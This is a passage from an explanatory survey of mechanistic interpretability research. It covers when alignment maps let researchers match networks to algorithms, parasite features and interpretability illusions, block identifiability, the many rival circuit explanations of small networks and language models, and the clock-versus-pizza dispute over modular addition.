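
If researchers place no limit on alignment maps, they can match almost any network that does a task to every algorithm for that task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves this under five conditions. It also reports experiments in which flexible maps matched algorithms to networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps are much more restricted, but parasite features give us reason to doubt that they are restricted enough.

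### A theorem with five conditions

Take a task, a network, and an algorithm that gives the right answers for the task. Suppose that an alignment map may re-describe each layer's activations in any way we like, as long as we can always convert the new description back into the old one. The theorem is that some map of this kind makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, provided that:

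1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some set of activations at that layer makes the rest of the network give that output, with no other output tied for first place.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a unit of its own, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
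5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The match holds for every intervention that inserts values some input could produce, which includes all interchange interventions.

The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* covers only networks that give the same answers as the algorithm, so it is narrower than the paper's summary, which says that any network can be matched to any algorithm. A network that recognises faces, for example, doesn't implement long division, because it doesn't give the answers to long division.

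The conditions are fairly mild for language models. Texts are countable, since each is a finite string of symbols from a finite list. Condition 2 could fail because ReLU turns negative sums into zero, which can erase the difference between two inputs. But the paper proves that a transformer, the network behind most language models, almost surely meets this condition when its weights are random, if we ignore rounding. The researchers also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small matching network and found no two hidden states the same. They repeated this check with ten random seeds. Condition 3 can fail in a model with a very large vocabulary, because its last layer may be too small to let every word rank first, though this seems to be rare in practice.

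### How the map makes the match

The proof is easiest to follow with the binary version of the matching task, which has only sixteen possible inputs. We can number them from 0 to 15 by reading each as a binary number, so (0, 1, 1, 1) is 7 and (0, 0, 1, 0) is 2. We then take one hidden layer of a network that does the task.

1. By condition 2, each input has its own hidden state in this layer, so an input's number also identifies a hidden state.
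2. Re-describe each of these states as a list that repeats the number. The state for input 7 becomes (7, 7, 7), and the state for input 2 becomes (2, 2, 2).
3. Pair the first coordinate with the variable B₁ (whether the first two objects match) and the second coordinate with B₂ (whether the last two match). The third is spare. Since each coordinate identifies the whole input, we can look up the value of either variable from its coordinate.
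4. Swap B₂ from input 2 into the run on input 7. The result is (7, 2, 7), which no input produces by itself, so we are still free to choose which hidden state it describes.
5. Work out the algorithm's answer. The first pair differs in input 7 and the second pair differs in input 2, so both comparisons are 0 and the answer is True. Now let (7, 2, 7) describe some unused hidden state from which the network answers True.

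Condition 3 guarantees that such a state exists. A tiny change in activations doesn't alter a clear answer, so there is a whole region of such states, and we never run out. The three coordinates allow 16³ = 4,096 combinations, of which 16 come from actual inputs. Once we have repeated step 5 for the other 4,080, every swap gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The full proof repeats this layer by layer, and condition 1 ensures that there are enough real numbers when there are infinitely many inputs.

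Condition 5 separately requires the description (7, 7, 7) to convert back into the state that input 7 actually produces. We can't choose the network's answer for that description, so the network must already answer input 7 correctly.

These steps don't depend on how the network gets its answers. We could match the same network to the tally algorithm by looking up different values in steps 3 and 5. The network only has to keep a record of its input and have some hidden state for each answer, because the map does the comparing. This resembles the network with two copies of the 81 hidden units and a table of 6,561 combinations, which met Chalmers's conditions without comparing anything. That network contained its own table, but here the table is in the map. As with Putnam's rock, whoever writes the table has to run the algorithm first.

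If we permit such maps, saying that a network implements an algorithm adds nothing to saying that it computes the function, provided the network meets the other four conditions.

### Maps that researchers can actually train

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes the map in the proof as extreme overfitting, since it depends on complete information about the network and every intervention. Experiments are needed to test whether training can find a map that also works on new examples.

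The researchers used distributed alignment search with three kinds of map. An identity map leaves the units unchanged, so the search is only over which units to pair with each variable. A linear map rotates the activation space. The non-linear map is a neural network whose layers can each be inverted exactly, with up to ten layers in the matching experiments.

They first trained networks with three hidden layers of sixteen units on the matching task, and the networks were right more than 99 per cent of the time. Besides the three-step algorithm, they looked for two others, one that makes only the left-hand comparison as a separate step and one that merely copies the first object before working out the answer in a single step.

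Where a variable seems to be located, the subject of Claim 3, can depend on which maps the researcher permits. Identity maps generally had the lowest IIA. With linear maps, IIA for the two algorithms that make comparisons was much lower in the third hidden layer than in the earlier ones. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. Someone who saw only the linear results might conclude that the comparisons take place early and that the last layer no longer represents them separately.

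Which of two algorithms a network seems to implement can also depend on whether the maps between network and algorithm must be linear. In another task, the input is six objects in three pairs, and the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, then combines the two results with AND. A second algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two pairs both match, then combines the results with OR. With linear maps, the algorithm that ends with AND had higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), especially in later layers, where IIA for the other algorithm fell towards 50 per cent. Both algorithms scored almost perfectly when non-linear maps were used.

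#### The algorithm that stayed near 50 per cent

The algorithm that copies the first object was an exception. Its IIA stayed at about 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist.

The most likely reason is that the non-linear map was too small. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99 per cent on those examples. With the usual 1,280,000, it could not get above 55 per cent even on its training examples.

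The spacing of the hidden states helps to explain why. In the third layer, the two closest states in the sample were about 0.0003 apart, and their inputs had the same results for both comparisons. The closest two states whose inputs differed in at least one result were about 0.015 apart, about 45 times as far. Among the raw inputs, the corresponding distances differed only by a factor of about two. The network had moved inputs with the same comparison results close together, which made it hard to recover exactly which object came first.

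The comparisons were easy to recover from the network and the individual objects were difficult to recover, which is evidence about how the network works. A large enough map could still recover the objects and hide this difference, so the experiment was useful partly because the map was limited.

#### Networks that cannot do the task

The researchers also tried the non-linear maps on matching networks with random weights. IIA for the three-step algorithm still exceeded 80 per cent with the most complex map. As training went on, simpler maps gradually matched its accuracy.

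They then turned to Pythia, a family of small language models, and a name-completion task called indirect object identification. A text might mention Juana and Kristi and end with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable between input and output, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then chooses the other name.

Of the four model sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights, only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless gave perfect IIA at all four sizes when the weights were random. They also matched the algorithm to the two smallest models after training, though less accurately. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA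 only for the fully trained model.

In five more training runs of the largest model, the researchers usually found a perfect match, but in one run they could not find a good map even though the model had learned the task. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

Condition 5 limits the theorem to networks that can do the task. The experiments don't show that a random network implements the algorithm either. If the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so a network that gets this input wrong will still get it wrong under any map. An exact causal abstraction is therefore impossible for such a network. IIA can still be high, because the base and source in a test are almost always different inputs, and a flexible map can use the difference between them to push the network towards the right answer. The experiments add to the theorem by showing that near-perfect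 IIA is weak evidence of implementation when the maps are flexible, even if it is measured on new examples.

The results depend on how new the test examples are. In the main experiments, no sentence appeared in both training and testing, but names could. When training and testing used separate sets of names, non-linear maps no longer worked on the random 410-million-weight model. On the trained model, they still gave perfect IIA, and linear maps did reasonably well. The maps that had worked on the random model seem to have depended on particular names.

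### The non-linear representation dilemma

A researcher who permits only linear maps will miss any variable that a network encodes nonlinearly, as at least some small recurrent networks do, but one who permits every map will find every algorithm for the task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that there is no principled way to decide how much extra complexity to accept in a map for a gain in accuracy. Researchers who use probes, small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations, had already debated how complex a probe should be without settling on an answer.

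One possible response is to compare the results of different maps. In the name-completion task, linear IIA rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did, whereas non-linear IIA was high from the start. This makes the linear result look more like a fact about the model. The researchers share this intuition but admit that they cannot argue for it formally. Even linear IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so the linear maps may also have supplied part of the solution. The researchers advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding.

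Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They keep their minimal notion of implementation, under which a network can implement all of these algorithms, but reject the assumption that every true claim of implementation explains something. This is consistent with their earlier inclination to say that the circuit with an idle comparison implements the matching algorithm.

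Their reply is consistent, but it gives "implements" a much weaker meaning than most researchers intend. Someone who says that a network uses the three steps usually means that it doesn't keep a tally. On the minimal notion, a network can implement both algorithms, so researchers have to show which one explains it better. Geiger and colleagues judge this largely by whether the algorithm helps us predict new cases. The map with 4,080 invented pairings would fail this test because it has no entry for any input its author did not consider.

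### When linear maps are not enough

Accepting that linear maps miss some variables does not resolve the dilemma, because these maps can also match a network to algorithms it does not use. This can happen through parasite features, which join a direction that separates inputs to an unrelated direction that moves outputs, as in the example of the idle unit that records gender.

Sutter and colleagues state exactly how well separated the states must be. Let d be the direction that separates the inputs and s the direction that steers the output, both of length 1. Their theorem requires that:

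- along d, every state in one class is above δ, and every state in the other class is below −δ;
- the network gives one output whenever a state is above θ along s, and the other output whenever it is below −θ;
- d and s are not parallel, and g/w > (m + θ)/2δ.

Here w is the largest difference along d between two states in the same class, m is the largest distance of any state from zero along s, and g is the smallest gap between a state and the nearer steering threshold.

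The inequality looks arbitrary, but it comes from two simple demands. Suppose for simplicity that d and s are at right angles. A linear map can then produce the swap

new state = base + (source's position along d − base's position along d) × (d + κs)

where we choose the number κ. The swap measures a difference along d and turns it into a movement along s, κ times as large. When the source and base belong to different classes, the difference is more than 2δ, and the movement must be large enough to take even the most distant state over the threshold. This works if 2δκ is at least m + θ. When they belong to the same class, the difference is at most w, and the movement must be too small to change the output, so κw must be less than g. A suitable κ exists if the inequality holds.

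For example, suppose that "woman" and similar subjects are between 1.1 and 1.3 along d, and "man" and similar subjects are between −1.3 and −1.1. All of them are singular and lie between −0.6 and −0.5 along s, and the model produces a plural verb when the state is above 0.1 along s. With δ = 1, the left side of the inequality is 0.4/0.2 = 2 and the right side is 0.7/2 = 0.35. If κ = 1, swapping from "woman" into "man" moves the state more than 2 units along s and makes the verb plural, while swapping from one male subject into another moves it at most 0.2 and leaves the verb singular.

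A rotation can't amplify the difference because it has to measure and move along the same direction. The corresponding theorem for rotations therefore requires δ to be greater than m + θ and also limits how much the states in each class may vary along d and s together. The states in this example are far enough apart to meet these stricter conditions too.

The proofs establish an exact match only if the network already computes the algorithm's function, a condition the theorems leave out. The theorem about unrestricted maps has the same requirement. The proofs show that swaps within a class preserve the network's answer, but this is enough for a causal abstraction only if that answer agrees with the algorithm's before any intervention. Suppose an algorithm chooses the verb by gender and gives a plural for female subjects. If the base and source subjects are both female, the swap leaves the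 network's singular verb unchanged, so the network still disagrees with the algorithm.

#### Gender, food and verbs

Language models don't choose "is" or "are" by gender, so the gender-to-verb-number task cannot reveal an exact abstraction. It can still show how easily a map connects unrelated directions. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on 400 pairs of sentences, including pairs with subjects of the same gender, for which the map was supposed to leave the verb unchanged. They scored each map by how much a swap raised the probability of the intended verb form relative to the other form. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 2.5 means this ratio rose about twelvefold.

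In Pythia-1B, rotations had only a weak effect, while rotations followed by a linear map on two coordinates had a strong one. The gap was smaller in Qwen2-1.5B, where the best scores were 2.03 for rotations and 2.83 for the richer maps. In GPT-2 Medium, however, rotations did as well as the richer maps, with a best score of 2.53 against 2.46. Researchers can't assume that rotations are safe just because they failed to create a parasite feature in one model. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations in GPT-2 Medium found parasites.

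In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had to judge whether sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" were positive or negative. The adjectives should determine the answer, but the richer maps could control it using the difference between food and entertainment, making the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. This worked even though the test used different nouns and adjectives from those in training. New names had exposed the maps for the random Pythia model, but new words did not expose these maps, because Llama already had a general distinction between food and entertainment that they could use.

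#### A plausible carry variable

A high score for a variable that represents carrying the one in addition is much more likely to mislead than a high score for a food variable in sentiment, because the carrying variable is a reasonable hypothesis.

Sutter and colleagues could also use the difference between carrying and non-carrying sums to change answers by any amount from one to nine, not just ten. Each amount worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time, so success with ten is not good evidence for a carry.

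They also moved test inputs to many points in the two-dimensional space that their richest maps had isolated, and recorded how the outputs changed. For both gender and carrying, the original inputs formed two groups along one diagonal, while the outputs changed along the other. The original inputs all lay in a region where the output stayed the same. When they instead trained a map on ordinary agreement in number between subjects and verbs, each group of inputs already lay in the region for its own verb form. A single direction then both separated the inputs and steered the output, as we would expect if the model uses the variable.

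The removal test gives weaker evidence. Removing the supposed carry subspace lowered Llama's accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, a very small drop for a variable that should matter in about half of all sums. But when the researchers removed ten random subspaces for comparison, the results varied by only about 0.13 percentage points, so the drop may not be pure chance. Even if this carry variable is a parasite, Llama might have a genuine one in a non-linear form that these maps could not detect.

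### The earlier dispute over interpretability illusions

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had raised a similar concern in 2024, which they called the *interpretability illusion*. Their illusion also combines two directions. The first separates the inputs but has no effect on later parts of the network. The second is dormant, meaning the state doesn't vary along it among ordinary inputs, but the output changes if a researcher moves the state along it. When a researcher intervenes along the diagonal between the two, the first direction determines how far the state moves, and the movement along the second changes the output. Makelov and colleagues argued that the result is misleading because it relies on a direction that has no effect on the rest of the network.

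Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can have a component in such a direction. Suppose a layer encodes "yes" as (1, 1) and "no" as (0, 0), and the next layer reads only the second coordinate. The variable lies along the diagonal, and half of the encoding has no effect. An intervention along the diagonal is still a perfectly good way to change "no" to "yes". (Atticus Geiger is a co-author of both papers, so this was not a dispute between two separate camps.)

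The reply is a convincing argument against a general rule that interventions must avoid directions that don't affect the network's output. But it doesn't apply to every case that Makelov and colleagues described, because both coordinates in this example vary with the variable, while a dormant direction doesn't vary at all until somebody intervenes.

Parasite features largely avoid Wu and colleagues' objection. The direction that separates the inputs may have real effects elsewhere in the network, and the steering direction may be active in ordinary use. For example, a model can use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are". The combination is a parasite because the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features.

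This also makes parasites harder to detect. A parasite can move the state for "man" to one that the model often reaches from plural subjects but never from "man". A test that rejects only states the network never reaches by itself would miss this, because the model does reach that state from other inputs.

The broader definition is harder to apply. Whether later layers ignore a direction is a fact about their weights, but whether two directions are causally independent is much less clear. Sutter and colleagues suggest that it is generally enough if the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, or if movement along one doesn't affect how the model responds to the other, though they admit that neither condition is necessary. For gender and verb number, we can decide from our knowledge of English. For arithmetic, researchers have to rely on tests like those with answers changed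 by three or seven, and may reasonably disagree about how many such tests are enough.

### Which re-descriptions keep their causal meaning

Limiting maps to linear ones can exclude real variables and still admit parasites. Recent work on *blocks* suggests a different limit. A block is a group of coordinates that together carry one concept, such as the two to four coordinates that some methods find for a visual concept. Two separately trained models may have corresponding blocks whose coordinates are arranged differently. A method has *block identifiability* if it is guaranteed to recover each block as a whole, but not necessarily the individual coordinates inside it.

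In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger ask whether this remaining freedom can change what an intervention on a block means. They start with an algorithm that is already a constructive abstraction of a learned representation, with one block for each variable. They prove that a re-description preserves every abstraction built on those blocks if it makes reversible changes inside each block and then, optionally, reorders the coordinates, and that any other re-description breaks at least one such abstraction.

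Mixing blocks causes problems even with two binary variables. Let X₁ and X₂ each have their own block and stand for their own concept. We re-describe them as Y₁ = XOR(X₁, X₂) and Y₂ = X₂. The simple intervention of setting X₁ to 0 then becomes setting Y₁ equal to Y₂, which doesn't give Y₁ a fixed value. The concepts also no longer have separate blocks, because the first depends on both Y₁ and Y₂, and the second depends on Y₂.

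The re-description that turned the circuit M* into the matching algorithm is of this type, since it replaced D₂ with XNOR(D₁, D₂). The map in the proof about unrestricted maps, where every new coordinate identifies the whole hidden state, is also of this type.

An abstraction can survive a re-description that mixes blocks. Suppose four binary variables are split into two blocks, and the first concept is XOR(X₁, X₂). Replacing X₁ with XOR(X₁, X₃) and X₂ with XOR(X₂, X₃) mixes X₃ into the first block, but the two copies of X₃ cancel when we compute the concept, so this abstraction survives. Zaghw and colleagues prove only that abstractions are not guaranteed to survive such mixing in general.

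Their result differs from the linear representation hypothesis on which maps are safe. A highly non-linear map is safe if it stays inside one block, but a rotation that mixes two blocks is unsafe, even though it is linear. This suggests that researchers should worry less about whether a map is linear and more about whether it combines things that the network keeps apart.

The theorem takes the blocks as given. We can start with either D₁ and D₂ or B₁ and B₂ as the separate blocks, and re-describing the circuit in terms of the other pair mixes them. The theorem applies equally well in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which variables the circuit really has.

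Zaghw and colleagues also tried to transfer interventions between separately trained models. They generated artificial data from two pairs of factors and trained eleven autoencoders, networks that encode an input and then reconstruct it from the code. Each code had two blocks of two coordinates. One autoencoder served as a reference, and four of the other ten reconstructed the data well enough to keep. The researchers changed one factor by editing a block in the reference model, then used maps between corresponding blocks to make the same change in the other four. They compared each result with the data the change should have produced. The normalised error was at most 0.012, not much more than the error of about 0.008 when these models reconstructed an unedited input.

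The transfer worked, but under favourable conditions. The autoencoders' design matched the way the researchers had generated the data, and the researchers used the known factor values to identify which block carried which concept. Finding the blocks without those values and testing the method on the representations of real neural networks are still open problems.

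## Whether a network's behaviour has one correct algorithmic explanation

Sensible limits on alignment maps stop researchers from matching a network to every algorithm for its task, but more than one algorithm may still fit. Explanations that pass the same tests may differ on which steps the network takes or where in the network those steps occur. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. By analogy, a method of interpreting networks has *identifiability* if its criteria allow only one explanation of a given behaviour.

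Researchers often write as if their methods find the one correct explanation, for example when they report finding "the circuit" for a task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough that they could list and check the possible explanations.

### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to state which logic gates the network uses to compute its answer and which units carry them out. The team searched for explanations in two ways.

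- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible circuit by itself, with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for logic gates that fitted the activations of its units.
- **Algorithm first.** They started with a formula for XOR and looked for groups of units that could carry its intermediate steps. A pairing was perfect if interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100 per cent for every step.

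The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas and found 159 perfect pairings, including some for each.

These totals are alarming, but they combine several kinds of disagreement. Méloux and colleagues give more detail about a second XOR network of the same shape, which had 59 perfect circuits. They list all 24 interpretations of one of them, and from the list we can work out why that circuit has so many.

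One reason is that the cut-off between 0 and 1 is not fixed. One hidden unit in this circuit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, the unit computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0, but with a cut-off of −0.003, it computes NAND, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1. Shagrir's device with three ranges of voltage raised the same problem.

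Another reason is that some combinations of signals never occur. In two of the interpretations, the output unit receives a pair of signals that can be (1, 1), (0, 1) or (1, 0), but no input to the network produces (0, 0). In one interpretation, the output unit negates the first signal and ignores the second. In the other, it outputs 1 only if the first signal is 0 and the second is 1. These two gates give different outputs only for (0, 0).

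Interchange interventions were more selective. Only four of the 56 XOR formulas the team listed had a perfect pairing with this network. Some of these pairings use the hidden unit with two possible cut-offs, and each of those treats it as separating "both inputs are 0" from everything else, which favours the cut-off of 0.321.

The four surviving formulas are too closely related to count as four competing explanations. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)". These two use the same units with 0 and 1 swapped, much as one gate can be described as either AND or OR. The other two are related in the same way and only add a redundant check to the first two.

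The location of the steps was not unique either. Two hidden units both indicate whether at least one input is 1, so a pairing of steps with units can use either. Méloux and colleagues count explanations that use different units as incompatible because they describe different causal paths. But a network can perform the same step in two places, so the two explanations conflict only if each also claims that its own unit is the only one that performs the step.

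#### Larger networks and different training

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect pairing, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the team had to skip the densest circuits.

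Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, though the number of explanations stopped falling at about four gates. Training to an extremely low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places where each one fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, yet the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

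They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209.

### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for the name-completion task in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They described the model as a graph of components and connections, and searched for a small set of connections with which the model could still do the task when all others were set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections.

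The two circuits each used about 4 per cent of the model's connections and always ranked the right name above the wrong one. Of the 2,351 connections that belonged to at least one circuit, only 96 belonged to both. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. When the team ran 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Other results in the same paper complicate this apparently strong evidence against a single mechanism. Three of the shared connections, which form one path from input to output, reached 86.7 per cent accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. When Chen and colleagues banned all three, their searches on the full task averaged only 52.3 per cent accuracy, about as good as guessing between two names. They could avoid the three connections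 only by splitting the task by the order of the names and finding a separate circuit for each order. So GPT-2 seems to have something like a core for this task, although it can do without any single part of it.

The test was also lenient, because a circuit only had to rank one name above another. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that had to get the name right with circuits that had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The stricter requirement narrowed the range of circuits that qualified. The least similar pair shared 34 per cent of their connections, compared with 6.4 per cent under the looser requirement.

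Two circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a sequence of words or word fragments. They found some circuits using common words and others using rare ones. The circuits' connections differed, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search procedure picks somewhat arbitrarily among redundant connections. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that they had trained to use two different rules.

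This reassuring result may not hold everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how its own alternative circuits behave and found that they were not interchangeable.

### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

Researchers often support an explanation by changing a small group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published an example involving 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. The model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" when Goodfire removed those neurons. Removing 18 random neurons made little difference.

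This shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all of it or whether other neurons would work as well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) investigated this in smaller models, with new groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone, recorded the 12 activations, and copied them into its run on the full question. The answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar".

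| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flipped the answer | Smallest subset that flipped it | Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer, so the selected groups had a real effect. But flipping an answer rarely required all 12 selected neurons, and in 17 of the 28 flipped cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough.

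Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and for the answer to the first step. Among flipped cases with a margin below 4, 13 of 15 had separate subsets that worked, compared with 4 of 13 with a larger margin. This result is tentative because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data.

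The link has a fairly simple explanation. The effect of a subset was roughly proportional to the sum of its neurons' individual effects, so when the margin is small, a few neurons can overcome it and there are many ways to choose them. If this is right, two separate subsets that each overcome the margin could be parts of one mechanism whose contributions add up, rather than two mechanisms. The results also cover only subsets of the 12 selected neurons, and other neurons in a model might work.

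Another experiment in the paper shows why a comparison with random neurons is not enough to establish what selected neurons carry. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin on questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with those from questions about other capitals, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the experiment gave no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

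### Comparing two networks without naming their algorithm

If one network has many acceptable explanations, asking whether two networks share "the" explanation seems hopeless. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing one. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and estimate this by comparing families of networks. The procedure works as follows:

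1. For each of the two networks, find the components that don't matter for the task. Change some of them to make variants that should still have the same interpretation.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat both comparisons many times.

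If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a congruity score near 1. The score is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high for networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflected how similar the programs were.

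They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name-completion task, for which earlier work had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a much larger one.

They also prove that a large difference in activations implies a difference in interpretation:

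ε ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

Here ε is a bound on the distance between the two interpretations, d is the distance between the networks' activations, and Δ is the largest difference between the networks' outputs. δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each network's activations are from being a linear re-description of its outputs, and L measures how sharply activations can change when the underlying circuit changes. The reverse inference, from similar activations to similar interpretations, is weaker. If an interpretation is so vague that very different networks implement it, similar activations are little evidence that the networks' interpretations are similar.

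The method doesn't completely avoid the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. Its first step requires a circuit, because somebody has to decide which components don't matter. Chen and colleagues' two nearly separate circuits would give different answers.

### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute over whether two networks use the same algorithm is about modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Most of the experiments use 59 numbers instead of 12. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer had learned to do modular addition with trigonometry.

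Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the clock algorithm. The network places each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a fixed angle. It adds the angles of the two inputs by using identities such as

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. In practice, a network uses several circles with different values of w. The identities require the network to multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input.

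Zhong and colleagues then trained a similar network in which attention was constant, so it could not multiply in this way. They concluded that it used a different method, the pizza algorithm, which takes the point midway between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock with 30 degrees per hour, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their midpoint is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock, the correct answer.

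The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock lacks. If the two inputs are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The score for an answer c is therefore

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

and its first factor shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides. This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the algorithms apart. In the network with constant attention, the score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b, and the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in scores on each circle, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. In the standard network, the score depended on a − b much less.

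Their explanation did not show how a layer doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they confirmed the doubling only by checking the layer's output for every input.

#### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Because 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors the way 91 can be split into 7 and 13. But each circle can still narrow the answer down to a group of numbers that are neighbours on that circle,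 and a few circles together leave only one candidate.

Any two algorithms will fit the same description if it is abstract enough. At the extreme, every network that adds correctly computes the same function. A shared description is interesting only if we can learn something from it that we couldn't learn from the list of answers. This one qualifies because it implies that the number of circles a network needs grows only logarithmically with the number of possible answers. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

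Several of the same researchers later made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025), concluding that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the layer where the two should first differ. The clock algorithm predicts that the activations for all pairs of inputs lie on a circle, while the pizza algorithm predicts a filled disc, because midpoints can be anywhere inside the circle. In both networks, the activations formed a disc. The researchers found the same similarity between the two designs in hundreds of newly trained networks.

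If they are right, the field's standard example of two networks using different algorithms for the same task was mostly a mistake. There may still be a difference in later layers, because the shared disc does not by itself explain why the right answer's score depended on a − b much more in one of Zhong and colleagues' networks than in the other. The dispute also gives some reason for optimism about identifiability. Nanda and colleagues had supported the clock account by removing parts of their network and observing the effects, but a new measurement then counted against it. This suggests that some rival explanations remain only because nobody has yet found the right experiment.

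### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

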